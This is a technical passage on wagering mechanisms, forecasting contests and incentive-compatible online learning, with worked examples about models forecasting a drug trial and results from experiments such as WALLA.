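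If all *n* advisors stake the same amount *w*, the formula reduces to the zero-sum score multiplied by *w*(*n* − 1)/*n*. Three advisors that each stake 1 therefore each receive two thirds of their zero-sum score.

Lambert and colleagues also derive the formula from *parimutuel* betting, the system used at racecourses, in which the winners share all the money in proportion to their stakes. A parimutuel bet can fail to show which outcome the bettor thinks is more likely. Suppose other people have bet $80 on a drug's success and $20 on its failure, and a newcomer thinks success has a probability of 0.7. A dollar on success returns about 0.7 × 100/80, or $0.88 on average, while a dollar on failure returns about 0.3 × 100/20, or $1.50. The newcomer should bet on failure, even though it thinks success is more likely.

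This happens because the payout formula divides by the total of the winning stakes, which depends on how everyone else has bet. Lambert and colleagues scale the payouts so that this total cancels. A bettor then does best to back the outcome it thinks more likely, whatever the others do, but it places the same bet whether it thinks that outcome has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. Paying bettors according to a proper score, instead of whether they were right or wrong, gives each one a reason to report its exact belief. The result is the weighted-score mechanism.

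### What the weighted-score mechanism guarantees

The weighted-score mechanism has *budget balance*, which means its payouts always sum to zero. Under *weak* budget balance, the principal may make a profit but never a loss.

It is also *incentive compatible*, because an advisor with a given stake does best by reporting its true belief, whatever the others report. An advisor's score appears twice in the formula, once on its own and once in the average, but the two terms combine into the score times a positive number, so the honest report is still best.

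*Individual rationality* means that an advisor, given its own belief, never expects to lose by taking part. An honest advisor expects its own forecast to score at least as well as anyone else's, so the condition holds. In the example, each of the three models has a positive expected payout under its own belief, even though the payouts must sum to zero.

*Normality* requires that an advisor's expected payout fall if a rival changes its forecast to what the advisor believes. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan, 2016) restates the slightly different original condition from 2008, under which a change of report that alters one advisor's expected payout can't move another's in the same direction.

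Finally, the mechanism is *sybilproof*: an advisor can't gain by splitting its stake among several false identities. If the second model in the example entered as two models with stakes of 1 each, they would receive 0.0525 each when the drug succeeded, for the same total of 0.105. An advisor can increase the amount it has at risk only by raising its stake, whereas under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule it could do so by adding a name.

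Lambert and colleagues prove that the weighted-score mechanism, with some proper score between 0 and 1, is essentially the only mechanism that meets the following conditions. It must divide all the stakes among the advisors, change smoothly with the forecasts, and treat all advisors alike. Splitting a stake must make no difference, and multiplying all the stakes by the same number must leave everyone's share unchanged. Moving a forecast to the true probability must raise that advisor's expected share and lower everyone else's. The principal may multiply every payout by a constant between 0 and 1, but this only makes the bets smaller. If the closer of two forecasts to the true probability must always earn more on average, even when the two err in opposite directions, the score must be the Brier score.

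The main step in the proof shows that a payout can't contain a term that depends jointly on two forecasts. A forecast equal to the true probability is best for the advisor who makes it and worst for the others, so a tiny change from it has no effect on anyone's expected payout. This is true whatever a second advisor reports, so any interaction between the two forecasts must average to zero when the true probability equals the first forecast and, by the same argument, when it equals the second. A quantity that takes one value on success and another on failure can average to zero at two different probabilities only if both values are zero. The payout is therefore a sum of separate terms, one for each forecast, and the other conditions determine how those terms combine. Hudson's uniqueness theorem gives the equal-stakes version of the formula from a different requirement, that advisors have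 no reason to steer the decision whatever the principal's preferences are.

### Winning whatever happens

The second model in the example wins 0.105 if the drug succeeds and 0.005 if it fails. A report like this, which earns a positive payout whatever the outcome, is called an *arbitrage*. Chen, Devanur and colleagues (2014), in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, found that the weighted-score mechanism allows an arbitrage whenever an advisor's rivals disagree.

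The simplest case has three advisors with equal stakes of 1, where two of them report 0.2 and 0.8. If the third reports 0.5, it scores 0.75 whatever the outcome. The other two score 0.36 and 0.96, and the outcome determines which gets which. The average of all three scores is therefore 0.69, and the third advisor wins 0.06 without needing to know anything about the drug. Any report between about 0.42 and 0.58 also rules out a loss.

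The advisor profits because the average of the rivals' squared errors exceeds the squared error of their average forecast by the variance of their forecasts. That variance is 0.09 here, and the advisor collects two thirds of it.

A mechanism can be incentive compatible and still allow arbitrage. An advisor who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to win about 0.087 by reporting it, and would win 0.06 for certain by reporting 0.5. But the honest report loses 0.1 if the drug fails, so a cautious firm might prefer the certain profit. An ignorant advisor can also use arbitrage to take money that the principal meant for informed ones. Chen, Devanur and colleagues point out that an advisor can't know which report is safe, because everyone reports at once. This is less reassuring when the advisors are public models, since a firm could ask its rivals' models the same question beforehand.

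Other mechanisms share this problem with the weighted-score mechanism. Chen, Devanur and colleagues prove that a mechanism allows arbitrage if payouts change continuously with reports, nobody loses when everyone agrees, and the mechanism is normal. When an advisor's rivals disagree with each other, normality means that the advisor expects to win more than it would if they all shared its belief. If they did all share it, the advisor would expect at least to break even, so its expected payout for honesty is positive whatever it believes. An advisor certain that the drug will succeed therefore wins if it succeeds, and one certain that it will fail wins if it fails. Because payouts change continuously, either one of these two extreme reports wins in both cases, or some report between them pays the same amount in both. An advisor who believes that intermediate report has a positive expected payout,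 so the report must make money whether the drug succeeds or fails.

### Keeping the surplus

Chen, Devanur and colleagues remove the arbitrage by changing what each advisor has to beat. The weighted-score mechanism compares an advisor with the average of its rivals' scores. Their *no-arbitrage mechanism* compares it with the score of a single combined forecast. With the Brier score, this can be the stake-weighted average of the rivals' forecasts, written *r̄*ᵢ. The payout becomes

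*w*ᵢ · (1 − *w*ᵢ/W) · [S(*r*ᵢ, *y*) − S(*r̄*ᵢ, *y*)].

When the rivals report 0.2 and 0.8, their combined forecast is 0.5, so an advisor that reports 0.5 now receives nothing. One that believes the probability is 0.7 and reports it expects to receive about 0.027. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on the advisor's own report, so honest reporting is still best. Advisors still don't expect to lose by taking part, and the mechanism is still sybilproof.

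The principal keeps the money that used to reward disagreement. With reports of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and equal stakes of 1, the principal makes 0.09 whether the drug succeeds or fails. The mechanism has only weak budget balance, but the principal is unlikely to object because the surplus is its profit. Chen, Devanur and colleagues also describe a version with a different combined forecast, under which the principal makes nothing if every advisor gave the actual outcome a probability above one half.

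The other loss is normality. Suppose three advisors with equal stakes report 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the second believes its own 0.4. Its rivals' combined forecast is also 0.4, so it earns nothing. If the first advisor changes its report to 0.4, the second should consider this an improvement. But the first advisor's error no longer offsets the third's, so the rivals' combined forecast rises to 0.55 and the second advisor now expects to win 0.015.

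This loss seems minor for a principal that wants honest forecasts, since an advisor can't change its rivals' reports just by changing its own. It would matter more if the advisors could share evidence before reporting, because an advisor would then sometimes gain by correcting one rival and leaving another in error.

### Stakes that are never really at risk

Both mechanisms leave most of the stakes untouched. In the first example, the three models stake 4 units between them, but only 0.2775 changes hands, whatever the outcome. *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering* (Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan, 2017) shows that existing truthful mechanisms generally have this problem. In one of its examples, four advisors each stake 1 and report 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Under the weighted-score mechanism, their maximum possible losses add up to less than a quarter of the total stakes.

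If an advisor can't lose its whole stake, the principal learns little from the stake about how much the advisor is willing to risk, and the advisor has a reason to lie about its forecast. Suppose the fourth advisor believes the probability is 0.7 and is willing to lose up to 1. If it reports 0.7 and declares a stake of 1, it expects to win 0.17. With that report it can lose at most 49 per cent of its stake, so it can safely declare a stake of 2.04, which raises its expected winnings to 0.26. If it reports 0.6 instead, it can lose at most 36 per cent, so it can safely declare 2.78 and expect to win 0.30. Honesty is best for any given stake, but the advisor also chooses its stake, and a less extreme forecast lets it choose a larger one.

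Freeman and colleagues instead require *Pareto optimality*, which means that once the mechanism has set everyone's payouts, no two advisors could make a further bet that both would want and could afford. They prove that no mechanism can combine this with the other main guarantees, which are honest reporting, willing participation and a principal that never loses money. This holds for any number of advisors, even if they all stake the same amount and even if an honest report only has to do as well as any other.

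For example, suppose two advisors have $100 each, and one believes a drug has a 0.4 chance of success while the other believes 0.8. Both would like to bet, and Pareto optimality requires them to continue until at least one has bet everything. The odds must lie between their beliefs, or one of them would refuse. Suppose the mechanism sets the price of a contract that pays $1 on success halfway between their reports, at $0.60. The optimist spends its $100 on about 167 contracts and expects a profit of about $33. If it reports 0.6 instead, the price falls to $0.50, it buys 200 contracts, and it expects a profit of $60. Each advisor therefore has an incentive to report a belief closer to the other's than its own really is, because that improves its odds.

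Fixing the price without looking at the reports would remove this temptation. But if the price were $0.50 and both advisors believed the chance was higher, both would want to buy, and the principal would have to take the other side of the bets. For each of the four properties, the table gives a scheme that lacks only that one. In the second and last schemes, an advisor can sometimes lie without losing anything, but it never gains by lying.

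| Scheme | Advisors want to take part | Honesty is a best report | Principal never loses money | No profitable bets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-score mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unlimited bets at a fixed price | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parimutuel consensus mechanism | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Principal keeps every stake | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The *parimutuel consensus mechanism*, which Eisenberg and Gale defined in 1959, finds a price at which the bets on success and failure match, and puts each advisor's whole stake on whichever side looks better at that price, given the belief the advisor reported. According to *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism* (Freeman and Pennock, 2018), it is the only mechanism that combines Pareto optimality, willing participation, budget balance, equal treatment, protection against false identities and *envy-freeness*.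 But an advisor can gain by misreporting its belief to move the price.

Freeman and colleagues propose the *double clinching auction*, which keeps honesty, participation and the principal's protection but only comes close to Pareto optimality. It sells two kinds of contract in simultaneous auctions with rising prices. One kind pays $1 if the event happens and the other pays $1 if it doesn't. The principal always owes exactly $1 on a pair made up of one contract of each kind, so it can safely sell any number of pairs for $1 or more each. It is hard to choose how many to sell without giving anyone a reason to lie. In simulations with thousands of forecasts from the online contest ProbabilitySports, this auction left fewer profitable bets unmade than the weighted-score and no-arbitrage mechanisms did.

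### Random payouts

The impossibility result covers only mechanisms whose payouts are certain once the outcome is known. Chen, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, avoid it with a lottery. They calculate the share of the total pot that each advisor would receive under the weighted-score mechanism, including its returned stake. The advisor's chance of winning the whole pot equals that share. In the first example, if the drug succeeds, the weighted-score mechanism would pay the three models 1.1725, 2.105 and 0.7225 of the 4 units, so their chances of winning the whole pot are about 29, 53 and 18 per cent.

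Each model's average payout is the same as before, so honest reporting is still best and no model expects to lose by taking part. The payouts still sum to zero after every draw. Arbitrage is no longer possible, because any model might lose its whole stake. That possibility satisfies the definition of Pareto optimality for random payouts, which requires that at least one of any two models that disagree could lose everything. Neither can then safely promise part of its stake to the other in a further bet.

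The drawback is that payouts vary widely. If the drug succeeds, the first model's payout averages 0.1725 but has a standard deviation of about 1.8. The most accurate model loses its whole stake 71 per cent of the time. Chen, Liu and Wang suggest running the lottery only some of the time and using the ordinary payouts otherwise, which they show keeps all the properties.

The lottery also doesn't give the advisors better bets. The two advisors who believe 0.4 and 0.8 each expect to win $8 under either the weighted-score mechanism or the lottery. If they bet their full $100 against each other at even odds, they would expect profits of $20 and $60. The lottery meets the definition by putting the stakes at risk, but it doesn't provide most of the gains that made Pareto optimality attractive.

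Another of their methods adds randomness to the outcome. The principal gives each advisor its own copy of the trial result, which is wrong with a known probability *e*, and corrects the score for the errors. If the copy says *z*, the corrected score is

[(1 − *e*) · S(*r*, *z*) − *e* · S(*r*, 1 − *z*)] / (1 − 2*e*).

Suppose *e* is 0.2, the drug succeeds and a model reported 0.8. Its corrected score is 1.16 if its copy is right and 0.16 if it is wrong, which averages to 0.96, its ordinary score. The errors increase how much models can win or lose without changing the averages. Chen, Liu and Wang again obtain all the properties by choosing the error rate carefully and pairing the advisors at random. The correction is also useful when the principal does not want to gamble, because it allows fair scoring when the trial itself is known to give the wrong answer a fifth of the time.

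Cummings and colleagues randomise payouts to protect privacy. They worry that an employee may be afraid to bet against a colleague's project, so they add enough noise that other people's payouts reveal little about what the employee reported. The mechanism's budget balances only on average, and more privacy makes an advisor's payout less sensitive to its own forecast.

### Advisors that learn from each other

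In the first example, all three models expected to win, and their expected winnings added up to 0.255. They can't all be right, since the payouts must sum to zero. Each model must think the others are mistaken and their reports contain no evidence it should consider. The theory of wagering mechanisms usually assumes such *immutable beliefs*, meaning that advisors don't revise their beliefs when they see what others report or stake.

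Without this assumption, the advisors may not want to bet at all. If they start with the same beliefs and differ only in their evidence, a rival's willingness to bet is a sign that it knows something. A theorem that Milgrom and Stokey published in 1982 implies that rational, risk-neutral advisors of this kind won't enter a zero-sum bet. Lambert and colleagues avoid this problem by supposing that people enjoy betting, or that the principal pays them to take part.

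Chen, Devanur and colleagues argue that the assumption is more realistic than its opposite, since people bet against each other all the time. Their example is an online advertising exchange, where companies' algorithms bet on whether a user will respond to an advertisement. The algorithms must bet within milliseconds, which leaves no time to analyze what the others are doing.

Even advisors that do take part may no longer report honestly. Under the weighted-score mechanism, an advisor's forecast affects its payout more when the others stake more. If their stakes depend on what they know, the total says something about the outcome, so the advisor should give more weight to the situations in which it will be large. Lambert and colleagues work out the best report exactly. Let *v* be the advisor's share of all the stakes and *q* its belief. It should report

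*q* − Cov(*v*, *y*)/(1 − E[*v*]),

where E[*v*] is the share it expects to have and Cov(*v*, *y*) measures how far that share tends to be larger when the event happens.

In their example, an event has an even chance of happening. The first bettor knows nothing and stakes 1 for fun, while the third knows the outcome and stakes 10. The second sometimes receives a signal that the event won't happen, in which case it stakes 10. Otherwise it stakes nothing. The total staked is therefore larger only when the event doesn't happen. The first bettor believes the probability is 0.5 but does best by reporting 42/85, or about 0.494.

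Lambert and colleagues show that the bias can't exceed E[*v*]/(1 − E[*v*]). For an advisor with 1 per cent of the stakes, the limit is about 0.01, and a bias of that size hardly matters. For three advisors with a third of the stakes each, the limit is 0.5, which is no protection. A principal with a small panel can avoid the bias by setting the stakes itself before anyone sees evidence. The stakes then carry no information, and honest reporting is an equilibrium again. Luo and colleagues let the models choose their stakes and remove the bias by weighting each model's score by its own stake alone, but the principal may then have to add money, up to a fixed maximum.

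### What the budget is for

When advisors are paid in money, the principal may have to choose between a balanced budget and willing advisors, since equally informed models gain nothing on average by betting against each other. Lambert and colleagues suggest two kinds of subsidy. In one, the principal adds a fixed sum to the pot, which the advisors share in the usual way. Three equally informed models with equal stakes would each receive a third of that sum on average, whichever drug the company tests.

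Alternatively, the principal can place a bet of its own. An advisor then profits from the subsidy only by forecasting better than the principal, and the principal may keep part of its money. But if the forecasts also guide a decision, this bet gives the advisors the same reason to influence that decision as a subsidised market does.

When the reward is a training signal, the developer can give out unlimited amounts, so the budget doesn't need to balance. A model in training also can't refuse to take part or make side bets with its winnings, so participation and Pareto optimality don't matter either. If the forecasts had no influence on what happened next, the developer could use an ordinary proper score for each model.

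If the models guide a decision, the total payout matters because it can give them a reason to favor one option. The ordinary Brier score pays honest models more in total when the company tests the more predictable drug, whereas the zero-sum score pays the same total for either drug. That total doesn't have to be zero, since adding a thousand points to every payout doesn't change the models' incentives. But adding even a tenth of a point only when the company tests the cheaper drug gives every model a reason to recommend that drug.

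Keeping the total payment constant does not remove the incentive to influence the decision when the models disagree. Suppose three models with equal stakes of 1 all give B a chance of 0.25, but give A chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Under the weighted-score mechanism, the middle model is sure to win 0.06 if the company tests A and gets nothing if it tests B. Its rivals' disagreement about A therefore gives it an incentive to steer the company toward testing that drug. The no-arbitrage mechanism removes this profit, so the middle model has no stake in which drug the company tests. But the model that gives A a chance of 0.8 still has an expected win, by its own forecast, of 0.135 from a test of A and nothing from a test of B.

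## When the prize is weight in the final forecast

A principal can also reward good forecasts with influence. The drug company might sign a long contract with the most accurate model, or keep consulting several models and give more weight to those with better records. This costs the company nothing, and its pooled forecast should improve as the better models count for more. But a model's weight then depends on how its score compares with its rivals' scores, so a model trying to increase its weight can benefit from a dishonest forecast, even under a proper scoring rule.

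### Winner-take-all contests

As an earlier example showed, a fixed prize for the more accurate of two models rewards exaggeration, and the exaggeration can escalate. Suppose both models estimate a drug's chance of success at 0.6. If both report this, they tie and a coin toss decides. If one reports 0.7 instead, it wins 60 per cent of the time. The other can then do better by reporting 0.8, and so on until both report 1. Neither can then gain by lowering its forecast, because the lower forecast wins only if the drug fails. The company learns only that both models' estimates were above 0.5.

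With three advisors, the best one may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has an even chance of happening. Alice correctly forecasts 0.5, Bob forecasts 0.9 and Charlie forecasts 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice could win half the time by forecasting 0 or 1 instead.

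Real contestants exploit this. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, runs an annual competition to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, prove that no contest can strictly reward honesty if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. When the contest covers a single drug trial and the rivals have already reported, an advisor's forecast can have only four results: the advisor wins whether the drug succeeds or fails, wins only if it succeeds, wins only if it fails, or loses either way. An advisor could hold any of infinitely many beliefs about the drug's chances, so advisors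 with different beliefs must sometimes have the same best report.

Witkowski and colleagues therefore pick the winner by lottery, using a mechanism called ELF. Each of *n* advisors starts with a 1/*n* chance of winning, which then rises or falls by 1/*n* times its zero-sum score. Suppose two models both put the probability of an event at 0.7, but one reports it honestly and the other reports 0.9. The honest model's expected score is 0.04 higher, so it wins 52 per cent of the time. In an ordinary contest it would win only 30 per cent of the time. When an advisor can win only one fixed prize, its best strategy is to maximise its chance of winning, whatever its attitude to risk.

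But the lottery often picks the wrong advisor. Even a perfect forecaster with hopeless rivals has at most a 2/*n* chance of winning, or 4 per cent with fifty advisors. With many events, the principal can instead run one lottery per event and give the prize to the advisor that wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the chance of picking the most accurate advisor approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

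Honest reporting is an advisor's best strategy in this longer contest only if news about one event would not change its beliefs about the others. A point on one event matters only when the race on the others is close. If a close race there is evidence about this event, the advisor should take that into account, and its best report may differ from its belief. Events involving two drugs that work in the same way would not be independent in this way.

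The longer contest also needs many events. Suppose a principal wants to be 95 per cent sure of choosing an advisor whose mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best out of 100. According to the bounds that Frongillo and colleagues prove, about 1,500 events are enough if everyone is honest and the highest score wins, and about 440,000 are enough with one lottery per event. Both figures are upper limits, but Frongillo and colleagues also prove that, as the number of advisors increases, the number of events needed grows much faster under the lotteries than under the highest-score rule. With 100 advisors, a perfect forecaster wins at most 2 per cent of the lotteries and each hopeless rival wins slightly under 1 per cent, so for a long time some lucky rival is likely to be ahead.

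They propose a compromise based on Follow the Regularized Leader, a standard family of learning algorithms. The principal still picks the winner at random, but the probabilities depend on total scores and change only gradually as the scores change, so a small exaggeration can no longer swing the result. Any report far from an advisor's belief does worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do, so sensible advisors stay close to the truth. The number of events needed grows no faster than in a contest among honest advisors.

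According to *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), no contest organizers are known to have adopted either design, partly because both involve chance. The paper's own mechanism, also called WOMAC, picks its winner without a lottery. It first finds which of an advisor's peers forecast most accurately and averages their forecasts for each event. It then scores the advisor by how close its forecasts are to those averages. Suppose an event with a 5 per cent chance happens. An ordinary contest heavily penalizes an advisor that sensibly forecast 0.06, while WOMAC might compare that forecast with a peer average of 0.04 instead of the outcome.

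Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the organizer can score forecasts against the true probabilities and the advisors' errors follow a suitable pattern, such as a normal distribution. They don't prove this for WOMAC, which only estimates those probabilities. They tested its accuracy on two past tournaments, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. In both, WOMAC scores predicted performance on new questions better than ordinary scores did. The forecasters had entered ordinary contests, so we can't tell from these data how they would have behaved under WOMAC.

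The method is also risky for a panel of similar AI models. Suppose one model finds that a drug damages the liver and forecasts a 0.05 chance of success, while the most accurate of the others forecast 0.6. If the drug fails, WOMAC gives the informed model a squared error of 0.30, whereas an ordinary score would give it 0.0025.

### Weights that carry over

A company that runs many trials can give each advisor a weight instead of choosing a single winner, and after every trial shift weight towards those that forecast well. It then uses the weighted average of the forecasts, or follows one advisor picked at random with probabilities equal to the weights. Researchers in *online learning* study such methods and judge them by their *regret*, which is the company's total loss minus the total loss of the best advisor in hindsight. The loss can be the squared error of the forecast. A method has "no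 regret" if its average regret per trial shrinks to zero over time.

A classic method is *multiplicative weights*. After each round, the principal multiplies each advisor's weight by 1 − ηℓ, where ℓ is the advisor's loss and η is a step size, then divides all the weights by their total so they add up to 1. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that this division rewards misreporting. In its example, one advisor believes an event has a 0.5 chance, while the others all report 0.

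Suppose there are ten advisors with equal weights, and η is 0.5. If the event happens, the nine others lose half their weight before the division. This makes the total much smaller, so each unit of weight the first advisor has kept is worth a larger share. The first advisor should therefore care more about scoring well if the event happens. Its best report is about 0.62, which raises its expected share from 12.57 to 12.66 per cent. Parimutuel betting has the same problem, because its payout formula also divides by a total that depends on the outcome.

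Earlier, Tim Roughgarden and Okke Schrijvers avoided this by assuming that an advisor cares about its weight before the division. Freeman and colleagues object that doubling everyone's weight gives nobody more influence.

Their solution is to treat weight as money and let the advisors bet it against each other. In each round, every advisor stakes a fraction η of its weight in the weighted-score mechanism, and its winnings or losses change its weight. If *v*ᵢ is an advisor's weight, ℓᵢ its loss and ℓ̄ the weighted average loss of all the advisors, its new weight is

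*v*ᵢ · [1 − η(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)].

The payouts add up to zero, so the weights still add up to 1 and the principal never has to divide by a changing total. In the example, an honest report of 0.5 now gives the advisor an expected weight of 11.13 per cent, compared with 11.06 per cent for a report of 0.62. Each advisor stakes only a fraction of its weight, because otherwise a good advisor could lose nearly all of it on one bad forecast and take a long time to recover.

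Freeman and colleagues prove that with *K* advisors, *T* rounds and a suitable step size, the regret is at most

2√(*T* ln *K*).

For ten advisors, this is about 96 over 1,000 rounds, or 0.096 per round. Over 100,000 rounds it is about 960, or less than 0.01 per round. The proof relies on the fact that no weight can exceed 1. The best advisor's weight starts at 1/*K* and grows whenever that advisor beats the average. If the average did much worse than the best advisor for long enough, that advisor's weight would have to grow past 1.

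No method has a better rate than this for losses in general, even when the advisors are honest. For squared error, Hedge, a close relative of multiplicative weights, can do better by averaging the forecasts, and its regret doesn't grow with the number of rounds. But Hedge doesn't guarantee that advisors will report honestly, and Freeman and colleagues leave open whether a method that does could match its regret.

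Later work shows why betting is a natural solution. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) points out that an advisor who wants the most weight will minimize its expected loss if its new weight is a linear function of its loss, but most standard methods use other functions. According to *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024), the only methods that reward honesty, within a broad class that updates the weights directly, are equivalent to a wagering mechanism with a balanced budget.

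Freeman and colleagues tested their method on forecasts of American football games from a contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight. Each season had 267 games, and in 2018–19 only 302 of the 15,702 contestants forecast all of them. In tests on groups drawn from these 302, the new method's regret was almost identical to that of multiplicative weights, though Hedge did better than both. Every method received the same forecasts, so the tests didn't measure any harm from the misreporting that multiplicative weights might encourage.

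The guarantee is much weaker if the company can consult only one model per round, for instance because each query costs money. It then has to pick models at random some of the time and divide the loss it sees by the probability of having picked that model, as it did with lotteries over drugs. For ten advisors and 100,000 rounds, Freeman and colleagues prove a regret bound of about 0.31 per round, more than thirty times the earlier bound. In the football data, the regret was far below that bound.

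A company may also want to pick a panel of several models each time. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) considers treating every possible panel as a single advisor. This preserves honesty, but ten models can form 120 panels of three, and for some goals the resulting regret bound is worse than necessary.

### Advisors that plan ahead

Freeman and colleagues' guarantee covers advisors that care only about their weight in the next round. An advisor that also cares about later rounds may gain by lying. In their example, two advisors have equal weights. The first believes that the next two events have chances of 0.7 and 0.6, while the second reports 0.4 and then 0.

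The first advisor expects to win the second bet, and the amount it can win is largest when the two weights are close to equal. It therefore benefits from a less risky first bet. If η is 0.5, its best first report is about 0.694 instead of 0.7. The gain is only about four millionths of the total weight, but nobody has shown that it is always this small.

Frongillo and colleagues show that under Follow the Regularized Leader, advisors that value influence in any mixture of later rounds report approximately what they believe. The regret still grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

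Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, give the first no-regret method under which exact honesty is best for advisors who care about their influence in future rounds. After each round, the principal runs a fresh set of lotteries, one for every round so far. In each lottery, it picks an advisor at random and gives it a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is that advisor's loss in the lottery's round. It then follows the advisor with the fewest points. An advisor's forecast affects only its own chance of a penalty, and fewer penalties help it in every later round, so its best forecast is the same whichever later round it cares about.

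As in the contests with one lottery per event, advisors are honest only if news about one round would not change their beliefs about another round. The method also learns more slowly when there are many advisors. Its regret grows with the square root of the number of advisors, while the regret of Freeman and colleagues' method grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. For 100 advisors, these factors are 10 and about 2.1. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that any honest method for advisors that plan ahead must have a similar slowdown, but they haven't proved it.

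### Reinvesting everything

Luo and colleagues study advisors who don't act strategically and always stake everything they have won so far. They replace the proper score with a simpler one, the probability the advisor gave to the actual outcome divided by the pooled probability of that outcome. Suppose two models with equal weights forecast 0.8 and 0.4, so the pooled forecast is 0.6. If the event happens, the first model's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8/0.6, or two thirds. This is exactly how Bayes' rule would update the probability that the first model is the correct one.

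With ten models and equal starting weights, the total regret never exceeds ln 10, or about 2.3, however many rounds there are. Luo and colleagues present this as a trade-off between low regret and honesty. The ln 10 bound isn't directly comparable with Freeman and colleagues' bound because it applies to the logarithmic score of the pooled forecast, which makes low regret easier to achieve.

A model can gain more weight on average by exaggerating than by reporting honestly. Suppose a model with very little weight estimates that an event has a 0.6 chance, and the pooled forecast is 0.5. Reporting 0.6 raises its weight by 4 per cent on average, while reporting 1 raises it by 20 per cent, even though the model would lose all its weight if the event didn't happen.

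### Letting each advisor choose its weight

The methods above base an advisor's weight on its whole record, so a model that is good at cancer questions and poor at heart disease questions gets the same weight for both. The model may be able to identify which questions it is good at. Luo and colleagues propose WALLA, a wagering scheme in which each model chooses a stake for each question and the stakes serve as weights in the pooled forecast.

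The weighted-score mechanism isn't suited to this. Let *w* be an advisor's stake, *u* the total stake of the others, and *b* the others' average score. The advisor's payout can be written as

[*wu*/(*w* + *u*)] · [S(*r*, *y*) − *b*].

The first factor always grows with *w*, so an advisor that expects to beat the others should stake as much as it is allowed, and one that expects to lose should stake nothing. The company therefore can't tell from the stake whether an advisor expects a large advantage or a small one.

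WALLA adds a charge that grows with the square of the stake. The payout is

*w* · [S(*r*, *y*) − *b* − *cw*],

where *c* is a positive number that the principal chooses, and *b* is a baseline that depends on the other advisors' reports and stakes but not on the advisor's own.

For any positive stake, the advisor's forecast appears only in S(*r*, *y*), which is a strictly proper score, so the advisor does best by reporting its belief. This remains true if the advisor changes its mind after learning what the others think, because *b* is still outside its control. The weighted-score mechanism does not guarantee honest reporting when stakes reveal information.

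To find the best stake, let A be the advisor's *edge*, the amount by which it expects its score to exceed the baseline. Its expected payout is *w*A − *cw*², which is highest when the stake is

A/(2*c*).

At that stake, the expected payout is A²/(4*c*). If A is 0.2 and *c* is 0.5, the advisor should stake 0.2 and can expect a payout of 0.02. Doubling its stake to 0.4 would reduce the expected payout to zero. An advisor with no edge should stake nothing, so no advisor has to accept an expected loss.

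The stakes are useful only if advisors can judge when their rivals have more information. Suppose two models forecast 0.8 and 0.4, and each treats its own figure as correct. Each expects an edge of 0.16, the square of the difference, so with *c* at 0.5 they stake the same amount and the pooled forecast is a plain average. The scheme does better if one model recognizes that it has probably seen less evidence and stakes nothing.

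An advisor can learn the best stake from experience. The formula for that stake holds for any forecast, even a poor one, so a firm can train its model to choose the stake without changing how it forecasts.

Luo and colleagues describe two versions of the baseline. WALLA I uses the average of the other advisors' scores, weighted by their stakes, and WALLA II uses the score of their average forecast. WALLA I allows the same arbitrage as the weighted-score mechanism. If a model's two rivals stake equal amounts on forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8, a report of 0.5 beats the baseline by 0.09 whatever the outcome. By staking a little on that report, the model would make money and also gain weight in the final forecast. WALLA II removes this advantage but does not satisfy normality.

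The payouts no longer sum to zero, so the principal may have to add money. If scores range from 0 to 1, the principal loses at most 1/(4*c*) on a question, however many advisors take part and however much they stake. With *c* at 0.5, that is half a point. A larger *c* lowers this limit and shrinks every advisor's best stake by the same proportion, so the weights in the pooled forecast don't change. The principal can make the limit as small as it likes, but the advisors' rewards shrink too.

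### What the WALLA experiments found

Luo and colleagues tested the scheme with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, and two medical models called Aloe and BioMistral. They froze the models and attached a small neural network to each. After the model processed the question, the network read the model's internal state and produced a stake. Each network learned only from its own model's payouts. For comparison, a centralized method called stacked generalization had access to all the models' internal states.

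In one set of tests, all the advisors were copies of the same model, and only one of them received useful evidence about each question. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, that copy saw the abstract of a relevant paper. Aloe answered 88 per cent of these questions correctly with the abstract and 63 per cent without it. With four copies, WALLA I was right 87.0 per cent of the time and a plain average was right 71.7 per cent of the time. With eight copies, the figures were 87.1 and 67.2 per cent.

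Luo and colleagues built another test, BayesX, to make the informed copy look less confident. Each question starts with a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and the evidence tends to move the correct answer towards 0.5. Methods that give more weight to confident models do badly on this test. With four copies of Gemma 2, weighting by confidence gave an average error of 44 percentage points, compared with 33 for an unweighted average.

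The table shows how the results changed with more copies. For PubMedQA, it gives the gap between the Brier penalties of the pooled forecast and the best copy on each question, on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. For BayesX, it gives the average distance from the correct probability, in percentage points.

| Copies | PubMedQA: plain average | PubMedQA: centralized | PubMedQA: WALLA I | BayesX: plain average | BayesX: centralized | BayesX: WALLA I |
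|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.208 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 33.0 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| 8 | 0.254 | 0.035 | 0.093 | 38.9 | 7.1 | 16.0 |
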